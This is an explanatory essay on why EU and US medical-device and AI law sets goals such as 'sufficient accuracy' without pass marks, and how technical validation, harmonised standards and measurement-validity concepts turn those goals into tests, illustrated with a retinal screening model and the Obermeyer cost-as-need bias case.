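# Why "safety" and "quality" are hard to test in medical AI, and what technical validation adds

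## What do the rules for medical AI ask for, and what is technical validation?

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms until sight is already failing, so health services regularly photograph the eyes of people with diabetes and have trained readers look for early signs. Software can now do that reading. A developer trains a model on thousands of retinal photographs graded by eye specialists, and the resulting program gives each new photograph a score. The program recommends a visit to an eye clinic if the score is above a certain level, and another photograph the next year if it is below. Such a program is a machine learning health system, meaning software for a medical purpose whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer.

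In the European Union and the United States this program is a medical device, and the law requires it to be safe and to perform as its manufacturer intends. Newer European law on artificial intelligence also requires accuracy and robustness. Few people dispute these requirements, but it is hard to decide whether a particular retinal model meets them. For example, someone has to decide whether the model is safe if it misses one diseased patient in ten, or one in fifty, and whether it is of good quality if it works on the camera in the developer's own hospital but does worse on a cheaper one in a pharmacy.

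### The legal wording

The European Union's main law on medical devices is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Its Annex I lists the "general safety and performance requirements". Section 1 requires devices to be "safe and effective" and any risks to be "acceptable risks when weighed against the benefits to the patient". For diagnostic devices, section 15.1 requires "sufficient accuracy, precision and stability for their intended purpose" and leaves it to the manufacturer to state the limits of that accuracy. For software, section 17.1 requires "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use", and section 17.2 requires development according to the state of the art, including verification and validation.

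None of these clauses contains a number, though another section of the same annex does. Section 10.4.1 bars certain devices from containing more than 0.1% by weight of substances that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, unless the manufacturer can justify it. A laboratory can measure the amount of the substance and report a breach, but it has no comparable quantity to measure for "sufficient accuracy".

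The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is similar. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes how the Act turns some of its ethical principles into binding requirements for "high-risk" systems. The most relevant requirement here, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is that such systems achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Article 15(2) tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring those levels, which suggests that the legislators did not already have them. Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics behind them. An inspector can check that the declaration is there, but Article 15 sets no standard for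 judging whether the declared figure is high enough.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, where legislators placed medical devices when they adopted the Act in 2024.

American law uses the phrase "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". The regulations of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises devices in the United States, add some detail. A device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks under the intended conditions of use. It is effective when its use gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. This is more specific than "appropriate", but someone must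 still decide how large a portion counts as significant.

### Where the definitions lead

Engineers usually consult a standard when a law is vague. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has carefully defined both "safety" and "quality", but its definitions are less helpful than one might hope.

ISO (2019), a guide for people who write medical device standards, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The MDR and ISO 14971, the risk management standard that device manufacturers follow, define risk the same way. For the retinal model, a manufacturer might identify the hazard as a wrong "no disease" result, the hazardous situation as a patient going home without a referral, and the harm as lost sight. Suppose the model misses 10 diseased patients in every 1,000 people it screens, and one in twenty of those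 patients loses sight before the next appointment. The risk is then severe loss of vision, with a probability of 1 in 2,000 per person screened.

ISO 14971 deliberately leaves open whether a risk of 1 in 2,000 is acceptable. According to ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), manufacturers must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO's stated reason is that different stakeholders put different values on the same risk, depending on the benefit they expect. A model that misses one case is a step backwards in a district where specialists already read every photograph, but the same model might save the sight of dozens in a district with no eye doctor. A manufacturer has to write its criteria down and keep to them, but it chooses them itself. Two firms could therefore set limits ten times apart, follow the standard faithfully,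 and both call their products safe.

"Quality" has the same problem. The 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the vocabulary for quality management, defined it as the degree to which an object's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements. (ISO published a new edition, ISO's *Quality management* (2026), in May 2026.) In the 2015 text, these requirements can come from customers and other "interested parties", which for a screening program means patients, clinicians, hospital buyers and whoever pays for the follow-up appointments. These groups want different things. An eye clinic with a long waiting list wants few false alarms, while a patient wants no missed disease, and with a given model, fewer false alarms means more missed disease. The requirements also include legal ones, which leads back to Annex I and "sufficient accuracy".

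So the definitions explain "safe" in terms of "unacceptable", and "quality" in terms of "requirements". They are still useful because they specify what kind of quantity to estimate and make it clear that someone must choose a limit, but they don't set that limit.

### Intended purpose and conformity assessment

In the European system, the manufacturer makes much of that choice by stating the device's "intended purpose". The MDR defines this as the use for which the device is intended according to the manufacturer's own label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. It defines "performance" as the device's ability to achieve that purpose "as stated by the manufacturer". According to ISO's notes, a statement of intended use typically covers details such as the medical indication, the patient population, the type of user and the setting.

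These details change what a manufacturer has to show in testing. Missed cases are more acceptable in a retinal model meant "to help ophthalmologists prioritise photographs that they will read anyway" than in one meant "to decide, without a specialist, which adults with diabetes need referral". A manufacturer therefore has some reason to claim little, but Article 7 of the MDR bans misleading claims in advertising as well as on the label. The risk analysis also has to cover misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a busy clinic that stops reading the photographs the model has ranked as low priority.

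Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a device meets the requirements. *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety* (Niemiec, 2022) describes how it works under the MDR. The regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. For most class I devices, the manufacturer declares conformity itself. For higher classes, a notified body must verify it. Notified bodies are organisations, generally private companies, that national authorities designate for this work. A device that passes receives the CE mark and can be sold across the EU.

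Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is class IIa by default. It moves up to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Blindness is irreversible, so on a literal reading the retinal model might belong in class III. Niemiec expects most medical AI to fall in IIa or IIb, which means a notified body will review it. Every class needs a clinical evaluation, but a new clinical investigation on human subjects is mandatory only for class III and implantable devices. Manufacturers of other devices must run one only where existing evidence leaves gaps.

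The notified body assesses the device partly against harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give those who follow them a presumption of conformity with the law. Beyond these standards, it has to interpret the law itself. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) reviews the existing rules and concludes that they already require medical machine learning to be safe, robust and reliable, though often "to an uncertain degree". It adds that approval depends strongly on how the auditing institution reads the law, and that the rigour of evaluations varies. One would expect this from wording like "sufficient" and "appropriate", but the paper is a narrative review that relies on earlier literature for this point, and it does not count cases in which two bodies judged the same product differently.

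### Sensitivity, specificity and related measures

Replacing such wording with a measurement starts with a few standard statistics. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 people with diabetes, and specialists who examine all of them find 100 with disease serious enough to refer. The counts are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 90 | 90 | 180 |
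| Model clears | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model clears, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Predictive values start from the model's result and give the share of people for whom it is correct. Of the 180 people flagged, 90 have the disease, so the positive predictive value is 50%. Of the 820 cleared, 810 do not have it, so the negative predictive value is 98.8%.

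In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of all answers that are right. Here that is 900 of 1,000, or 90%. A program that cleared everyone without looking at any photographs would also be right 90% of the time, but it would miss every case of disease. A law that requires accuracy without naming a measure therefore leaves out something important.

Predictive values also depend on how common the disease is. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence p,

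positive predictive value = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)).

Suppose the same model is used in a clinic where only 20 people in 1,000 have referable disease. If sensitivity and specificity hold, it catches 18 of them but also flags 98 healthy people. The positive predictive value drops from 50% to about 16%, so about five out of six referrals are unnecessary. Sensitivity and specificity may also change, since a population with milder disease may well be harder to read.

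All these figures assume a fixed cut-off on the model's score. Lowering the cut-off makes the model flag more people, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives a curve, and the area under that curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. If each of the 100 diseased people is paired with each of the 900 healthy ones, the AUC is the fraction of the 90,000 pairs in which the diseased person has the higher score, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but it only measures ranking. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, yet would badly mislead a clinician who read the scores as probabilities. The AUC also covers every possible cut-off, while the product is used on patients only at the one the manufacturer set.

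### Technical validation and its neighbours

These statistics are the beginning of technical validation. *Machine Learning for Health*, an editorial by Oala, Murchison and colleagues (2021), divides an audit of a health model into technical validation, clinical evaluation and regulatory assessment. The editorial grew out of a joint effort that the International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization began in 2018. Its contributors came from universities, hospitals and public bodies, as well as manufacturers such as Siemens Healthineers and Philips.

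Technical validation means applying quality tests to the data and the model to find how the model could fail. For the model, Oala and colleagues list tests of predictive performance, robustness, interpretability, disparity and uncertainty. For the retinal program, a robustness test might blur or darken the photographs by set amounts, or swap the camera, and record how much sensitivity falls. A disparity test compares results between groups of patients. Uncertainty includes calibration, which means that among people to whom the model gives a 20% chance of disease, about 20% should have it. Interpretability concerns what the output depends on. For example, Petersen and colleagues mention a system that diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patient traits and hospital process variables, almost regardless of the X-ray, and a melanoma model that surgeons' ink marks on the skin could sway.

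Auditors also check whether the test set is large enough, has gaps or biases, resembles the patients the model will be used on, and is labeled correctly. If the specialists who graded the photographs often disagreed, a measured sensitivity of 90% partly reflects their grading. With 100 diseased patients in the test, an observed sensitivity of 90% is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 83% to 94%. Oala and colleagues call statistical analysis a common pitfall in both research and industry. They also point out that nobody can test whether a model still works when the imaging device changes if the dataset does not record which device took each image.

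Clinical evaluation is the collection and appraisal of clinical data to judge whether a device is safe and performs as intended in patients. Oala and colleagues include the device's usefulness in the clinical pathway, the cost-effectiveness of clinicians working with it, and whether it benefits the intended users. They warn that good machine learning statistics do not guarantee clinical utility. One of their examples is large diabetic retinopathy projects, where a correct referral helps only if the patient gets to the eye clinic.

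Regulatory assessment checks the product and its paperwork against laws such as the MDR, standards such as ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 (on developing and maintaining medical software), and regulators' guidance. The group behind the framework turned these sources into a checklist of verifiable items for manufacturers and regulators. It also ran trial audits, in which auditors tested a draft procedure on real models.

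These parts overlap. Technical validation and clinical evaluation both include checking whether the test data resemble the intended patients. According to Niemiec, European guidance on medical software counts "technical performance" as one of three components of *clinical* evidence, along with clinical performance and a valid link between the software's output and the medical condition. A manufacturer in Europe may therefore file much of its technical validation inside its clinical evaluation. The argument here is about testing the data, the model and its outputs, wherever the results are filed.

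Oala and colleagues present their framework as a path to reliable use of machine learning in health care. A stronger claim worth testing is that legal terms like "safe", "accurate" and "robust" cannot be enforced without technical validation, because nothing else turns them into requirements a system can fail. The retinal model makes this plausible, since it is hard to see how a regulator would object to "insufficient" accuracy that no one had measured. But regulators can also punish a firm for skipping its risk analysis. A clinical trial can show that patients do worse with a device, without anyone examining the model, and a court can award damages to someone who lost their sight. If such measures can give the legal terms enough force by themselves, the stronger claim is wrong.

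## Why does the law state goals rather than tests, and can standards fill the gap?

Legislators can set numerical limits when they want to, as the Medical Device Regulation's 0.1% limit on harmful substances shows. They could have set one for retinal models too, such as a sensitivity of at least 90% on a specified set of photographs. Legal scholars have debated for decades when such limits are worthwhile, and their work suggests that open wording is sometimes sensible.

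### What it costs to write a test in advance

The best-known analysis is *Rules versus Standards* (1992) by Louis Kaplow, a lawyer and economist at Harvard. Kaplow calls a law a rule if lawmakers settle its content before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 90 km/h, and a "standard" if a judge or official settles it afterwards, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Engineers use "standard" for a detailed technical document, which is much closer to Kaplow's rule, so "goal" is a less confusing name for what he calls a standard.

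A rule is expensive to write because somebody has to find out the right content in advance. A goal is cheap to write but expensive to use. Each firm has to work out what it requires, often with paid advice, and each official has to work it out again when judging a case. The better choice therefore depends largely on how often the same situation comes up. In simplified form, if a rule costs F more to write than a goal, and saves c each time someone applies it, the rule is cheaper overall once the number of applications, n, is large enough:

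n > F / c.

Suppose an agreed accuracy test for retinal programs would cost €3 million in research and negotiation, and would save €150,000 per product in consultants' fees, extra studies and arguments with the notified body. (Both figures are invented.) The test would pay for itself after 20 products.

Fast-moving technology makes that harder to achieve. If experts have to redo the test every three years, more than 20 products have to arrive in each three-year period. An outdated test can also do harm. A test for programs that sort photographs into "refer" and "do not refer" cannot be used on a later program that writes a paragraph about each photograph. The goal of "sufficient accuracy" for the intended purpose covers both programs, and a notified body can expect more of each new product as the state of the art improves.

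The drawback of stating a goal is that people who can't predict how an official will read it may take too little care or too much. For example, a firm might run studies in five countries when one would have been enough, or run none at all. Court rulings can reduce this uncertainty because each one turns part of the goal into something like a rule. That has not happened yet for the AI Act. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) found no case law, guideline, benchmark or adopted standard that clarifies what an "appropriate level of accuracy" is.

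### Regulating methods, results or management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's work that it governs. Technology-based regulation prescribes the method, and might require two eye specialists to grade every training photograph. Performance-based regulation prescribes the result, such as a maximum share of missed cases, and lets the firm choose the method. Management-based regulation requires the firm to look for its own hazards, plan how to control them, and keep records. Examples include food safety plans and the risk management that ISO 14971 requires.

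Coglianese and Lazer argue that prescribing a method works when firms are similar enough for one method to suit them all, and that prescribing a result works when regulators can measure the result at a reasonable cost. Management-based regulation is for cases where neither condition holds. Medical machine learning often looks like such a case, because products differ a great deal and lost sight may take years to show up. The weakness of this approach is that a firm can write an excellent plan and still make a poor product. An inspector who doesn't know what good performance looks like will struggle to spot the problem.

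Performance-based regulation can go wrong too. *The Law of the Test* (2017), by Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, examines Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during it. The cars passed, and then polluted far more on the road. A developer could get a similar result without intending to cheat, by tuning a retinal model against a public test set until it does better there than it will in a clinic.

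Annex I of the MDR requires "sufficient accuracy" but gives no measure or limit for it. An inspector can therefore only check whether the manufacturer chose its own by a reasonable process. In practice this is management-based regulation, although the wording looks performance-based because it describes a result. For the law to govern results, the missing measure must come from somewhere else.

### From essential requirement to harmonised standard

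In the European Union, the tests usually come from technical standards. Legislators set the goals, engineers write the tests, and a product that passes them is legally presumed to meet the goals.

Protection against electric shock shows how a standard can turn a vague legal goal into a test. Section 18.7 of the MDR's Annex I requires manufacturers to avoid the risk of accidental shocks "as far as possible", which is as vague as anything in the rules on accuracy. But IEC 60601-1, the international standard for medical electrical equipment, sets a limit that a laboratory can check in an afternoon: in normal use, no more than 10 microamperes may leak through a part in direct contact with the heart. The European version of this standard had harmonised status under the directive that preceded the MDR.

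The process starts with an "essential requirement" in the law. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that, under EU policy, these requirements should specify the results to achieve or the risks to address, but not the technical solutions. They should also be precise enough that engineers can write specifications from them, and that firms and authorities can assess compliance even when no specification exists. The phrase "an appropriate level of accuracy" is arguably too imprecise for assessing compliance without a specification.

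Next, the European Commission sends a standardisation request to the European standards organisations, which for the AI Act is M/593. CEN and CENELEC, which cover general and electrical engineering respectively, accepted it in May 2023 (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in Vagueness*). Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the standards, adapting international ones where it can. The request defines accuracy as an AI system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and states that this should not be confused with "statistical accuracy".

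Once a finished standard has been assessed against the request and the law and has passed, the Commission can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. It then becomes a harmonised standard and gives a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that a product made to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't. A firm may prove compliance another way, but it is responsible for meeting the legal requirements either way. Most firms prefer a test they can measure, such as one for leakage current, to a debate about what "as far as possible" means.

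### Why learned behaviour is harder to standardise

Leakage current suits this process well. Engineers agree on what it is, an instrument can measure it, and a device gives much the same reading wherever it is tested. Less leakage is better, and a strict limit does not make patients worse off, except perhaps by raising the device's price.

The sensitivity of a retinal model has none of these advantages. It varies with the patients, the camera and the grading, and raising it means more false alarms. A committee that set a minimum sensitivity would be deciding how many unnecessary referrals to accept for each patient whose sight is saved.

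For this reason, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that standards will settle what "appropriate" means. They write that European standards committees usually avoid hard questions of value, and that scientists have no general agreement on acceptable error rates or trade-offs across the many uses of AI. Existing international standards on software testing and machine learning evaluation mostly describe procedures and give little guidance on acceptable performance. They predict that the AI Act's standards will do the same, leaving the important choices to providers (the firms that develop the systems) and eventually to enforcement agencies.

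This is a forecast, and medicine offers some evidence against it. ISO 81060-2, the international standard for testing automated blood pressure monitors, contains a pass mark. A manufacturer tests the monitor on at least 85 people against trained observers with stethoscopes. The average error may be no more than 5 mmHg, with a standard deviation of no more than 8 mmHg. A committee had to decide how much error doctors and patients should tolerate, because those figures can't be derived from physics. It had a narrow task, one kind of device and an accepted reference method. Retinal screening could conceivably reach the same position if specialists agreed on how to grade the photographs.

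The forecast is more convincing for the standards the AI Act relies on. These are "horizontal", meaning they cover every high-risk use, from exam marking and law enforcement to medicine, so no single error rate could make sense for all those uses.

### Where the standards stand

The main document for accuracy is the draft standard prEN 18229-2, *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 2: Accuracy and robustness*. It should explain how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics, and what a provider has to document. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote that it was still in preparation, as were two more specific technical reports on computer vision and natural language. They expected even those two reports to give little explicit guidance on values or on the risks of a particular use.

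The most relevant international series on robustness is ISO/IEC 24029, which covers neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues reviewed it in late 2025 and found it very general. Part 1 surveys three families of methods. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops from an undisturbed baseline, formal methods prove mathematical guarantees under restrictive assumptions, and empirical methods rely on experiments and expert judgement. The European bodies have adopted Part 1, but as a technical report, which does not give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act as a harmonised standard in the Official Journal would. Part 1 also describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no retinal program could do because all of them will fail on a black photograph.

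| Document | What it covers | Status | Sets a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness under the AI Act | Draft in April 2026 | None expected |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Survey of robustness methods for neural networks | Published and adopted in Europe | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for robustness | Published, but not a European standard in late 2025 | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Deliberate attacks on the input, and changes in the data | Planned in late 2025 | Not yet known |
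| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model and vocabulary for AI systems | Published and adopted in Europe | No |
| BS/AAMI 34971 | Applying ISO 14971 to machine learning | Published in 2023 as guidance | No |

ISO/IEC 25059 defines performance as how well an AI system carries out its intended tasks, and it lists possible threats to robustness, including biased data, invalid data and external interference. BS/AAMI 34971, from the British and American standards bodies, is the most specific to medicine of these standards. It covers the steps of ISO 14971 for manufacturers and lists hazards typical of machine learning, such as training data that leave out some kinds of patients. Like ISO 14971, it lets the manufacturer decide which risks are acceptable.

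The benchmarks promised in Article 15(2) of the AI Act are further behind. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, it was uncertain in April 2026 whether anyone was developing them or what form they would take. Researchers have built their own benchmarks. Tamponi and colleagues mention RobustBench, which tests models against deliberate attacks, and WILDS, which tests them on data that differ from their training data. But the Act doesn't specify which benchmarks would be appropriate or who should maintain them, and a benchmark can become outdated within months.

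The whole standards programme is late. The standards requested under M/593 were due by 30 April 2025. By late 2025, JTC 21 had 15 published standards and 25 activities under way, and expected completion had slipped to early 2026. Legislators have since postponed the legal duties, partly because the standards were not ready.

### A general layer and a medical layer

Tamponi and colleagues blame some of the vagueness on conflicting instructions. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, wanted a small number of horizontal requirements, with sector-specific ones only when strictly necessary, but also wanted them "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to guide a provider's choice of tests. Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible and prefer the wording of request M/593, which calls for concrete, verifiable specifications and allows separate ones for particular domains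 and uses. Where a standard can't cover every purpose, it should at least offer a range of technical options and guidance on applying them.

They propose keeping horizontal standards for shared principles and vocabulary, and adding domain-specific standards underneath. Each domain would have a catalogue of relevant disturbances, with their causes and possible remedies. For retinal screening, the catalogue might include a change of camera, poor focus, and the cloudy lenses of patients with cataracts. The standards organisations would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks. Providers could add their own methods and experiences, so the repository could change faster than a formal standard. The repository would also cover regulatory sandboxes, where firms test systems under an authority's supervision.

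This would be a real improvement for medical device makers. Robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which disturbances, and a medical standard could specify both for a whole class of products. Two manufacturers of retinal programs would then run comparable tests, and a notified body could ask why one of them had left out the cheaper camera.

The proposal does less to settle the pass mark. Tamponi and colleagues want guidance on how to set acceptable thresholds, but providers' contributions to the repository would be purely informative, and providers would still choose their direction at each stage. The domain standards would come from the organisations that have already missed the deadline for the general ones. By Kaplow's reasoning, a detailed standard is worth the effort of writing only if enough similar products will use it. That might be true for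 retinal screening, but probably not for a program for a rare metabolic disease.

### Which law will apply to medical devices

Legislators are still deciding which law the standards should support while engineers draft them. Annex I of the AI Act lists older product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by Section A laws, which include the MDR. For products covered by Section B laws, most of those requirements don't apply directly and have to be added through the sector's own rules.

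In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to MedTech Europe, the trade association for the medical technology industry, the EU institutions disagreed about how the Act should apply to devices. The Commission wanted it to keep applying directly, but from a later date. The European Parliament wanted to integrate the AI requirements fully into sector laws. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted both sets of requirements to apply in parallel. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* reports that the position Parliament adopted on 26 March 2026 would have removed Section A and moved its laws, including the MDR, to Section B.

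Parliament did not get the change it wanted for medical devices. Under the deal of 7 May, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, devices that need a notified body remain high-risk AI systems, and their manufacturers have to satisfy both the AI Act and the MDR. The duties start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission may exempt devices from particular AI Act requirements where the MDR already imposes equivalent ones. The deal also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so an AI feature that only adds convenience no longer makes a device high-risk unless its failure would endanger someone. Machinery makers got more relief, because their AI products need to comply only with the sector's safety rules, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Parliament approved the package by 423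 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and it has been in force since 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A separate proposal has reopened the dispute. COM(2025) 1023, which the Commission published on 16 December 2025, would reform the MDR and its sister regulation on laboratory tests. Its purpose is to reduce regulatory burdens on manufacturers, according to a summary by the European Parliament (2025). It would also amend Annex I of the AI Act, so that the device rules become the main framework and the Act applies to devices only to a limited extent. In September 2026, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, some of which are notified bodies, warned that this would take medical devices out of the AI Act as part of the MDR reform (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026).

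Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee's text largely retains the Commission's proposal, with some changes. On the same day, TÜV-Verband warned that fewer independent tests and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the plan to move devices out of the Act survived the vote in some form. The vote does not yet change the law, because Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the reform, and the Council defended parallel requirements only months ago.

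### The arguments over the move

Industry's main complaint is duplication. BVMed's *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der EU-Kommission zu Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen* (2025), a letter to the German economics ministry on behalf of several industry associations, welcomed the aims of both laws but objected to their overlap. Quotidiano Sanità's *Dispositivi medici con AI. Sei organizzazioni europee chiedono un unico percorso regolatorio* (2026) reports that six European organisations, including MedTech Europe and the radiotherapy society ESTRO, asked Parliament and the Council for a single regulatory path in October 2026.

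*Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by MedTech Europe's digital health director Alexander Olbrechts (2026), gives the example of software for detecting cancer in tissue samples. Under the MDR, its developer already has to show clinical validity and manage safety over the product's whole life. Olbrechts argues that a separate procedure for the AI component would repeat that work without adding any meaningful safety check. Under this proposal, the requirements on data, transparency and human oversight would remain, but the notified bodies that know the device would assess them in its clinical context.

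Two days before Parliament's March vote, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by three legal and technology researchers, argued for keeping devices in Section A. It disputes that the AI Act creates a parallel system, because legislators designed the Act so that firms could show compliance within the existing conformity assessment. It also argues that device law was not built to address biased training data or unequal results between groups of patients. Under Section B, the safeguards would depend on delegated acts (detailed rules that the Commission adopts later) and future standards, with no guaranteed date or scope.

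The Health Action International paper makes the stronger argument about parallel systems. Taylor Wessing, whose clients are more likely to be manufacturers than patients, also advises firms to build the AI Act's requirements into their existing quality system and MDR documents. Some duplicated paperwork would remain, but the Commission can now remove it piece by piece.

The paper's argument about timing is weaker. It called for safeguards that apply immediately, but the AI Act's duties for devices had not started in March 2026 and now won't start until August 2028. If the Commission wrote detailed requirements into the MDR before then, protection for patients would not be delayed. Olbrechts concedes that the transition could leave a period when neither law clearly applies, and wants specific AI requirements in Annex I of the MDR with clear dates. Given how late the AI standards are, it would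 be risky to count on those requirements being ready in time.

The largest practical difference may be for hospitals. The AI Act puts duties on "deployers", the organisations that use a system, as well as on its manufacturer. A clinic using a retinal program would have to follow the instructions for use and monitor the program's performance. The MDR deals mainly with manufacturers, so Health Action International fears in its paper that these duties would disappear. Germany's medical association, the Bundesärztekammer (2026), shares that concern and wants the part of the MDR that would authorise the delegated acts to name human oversight and deployers' duties explicitly. It also rejects the Commission's wording that these acts should take the AI requirements "into account", because that would permit weaker ones. Olbrechts's own proposal would carry over the chapter of the AI Act that contains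 the deployers' duties, so industry and doctors may disagree less on this point than their campaigns suggest.

Neither outcome would set a minimum score for "accuracy". But the AI Act does require the manufacturer to justify its choice of metrics and to report expected accuracy both overall and for the relevant groups of people. If a delegated act took those duties "into account" but left out the requirement for separate group figures, a notified body could find it harder to notice that a retinal program works worse for some patients.

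## What must be decided before a word like "accurate" or "robust" can be tested?

Whichever law ends up governing AI in medical devices, someone has to turn "accurate" and "robust" into numbers, and for now that is mostly the manufacturer. This takes several decisions. The first is what each number should represent, and a developer can get that wrong before choosing any metrics.

### Concepts and measurements

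Social scientists have long dealt with this problem, because no instrument can directly measure things like intelligence or social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains their methods to computer scientists and calls such things "unobservable theoretical constructs". Researchers have to infer these constructs from what they can observe, using assumptions about how the two are related, and those assumptions need testing too.

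Even measuring height takes assumptions. If h is a person's true height, the nth reading is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where εₙ is the error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. But Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, and men overstated theirs by more. Averaging a thousand such profiles would give a very precise wrong answer, and it would be further off for men.

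A measurement is reliable if it stays the same as long as what it measures does. Jacobs and Wallach mention a model that judged teachers by their students' test results, under which a respected New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it stands for. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not a valid measure of weight.

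The retinal model's accuracy is fairly easy to test because specialists can grade the same photographs. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites a 2016 evaluation in which a retinal system showed high sensitivity and specificity against ophthalmologists' grades on existing photographs. That result supports the claim that the system grades photographs much as specialists do. Showing that it can decide who needs referral in a particular clinic requires more evidence, because graders disagree, photographs leave out clinical context, and patients differ between clinics.

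"Safe" is further from anything a developer can measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of safety tests for AI in general, describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which designers reduce safety to a set of scenarios and then reduce the scenarios to scores. Retinal screening similarly uses disagreement with the graders as a proxy for missed disease and missed disease as a proxy for lost sight, and either proxy can fail separately.

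### When cost stood in for need

A well-known American case shows how much damage a bad stand-in can do. Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so they use commercial algorithms to find the patients who should benefit most. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the largest of these tools.

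The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They also had the insurance data behind the scores and the patients' later diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. The health system automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

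At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score. To estimate the effect on access to the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

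The cause was the algorithm's target, which was next year's medical costs. It predicted these well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so a developer who checked the cost predictions separately for each race would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination within the health system.

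Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of evidence for construct validity, and stress that validity is always a matter of degree. Here is how cost does on each of them as a measure of need:

| Kind of validity | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, sicker patients usually cost more |
| Content | Does it cover the concept and nothing else? | No, cost also depends on access to care |
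| Convergent | Does it agree with accepted measures of the same thing? | Broadly, cost and illness are highly correlated |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else by accident? | Yes, race, through unequal access |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measurement? | Not equally, the same predicted cost goes with worse health in Black patients |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already believe about the concept? | Poorly, it understates known racial gaps in health |
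| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Sicker Black patients lose places to healthier White patients |

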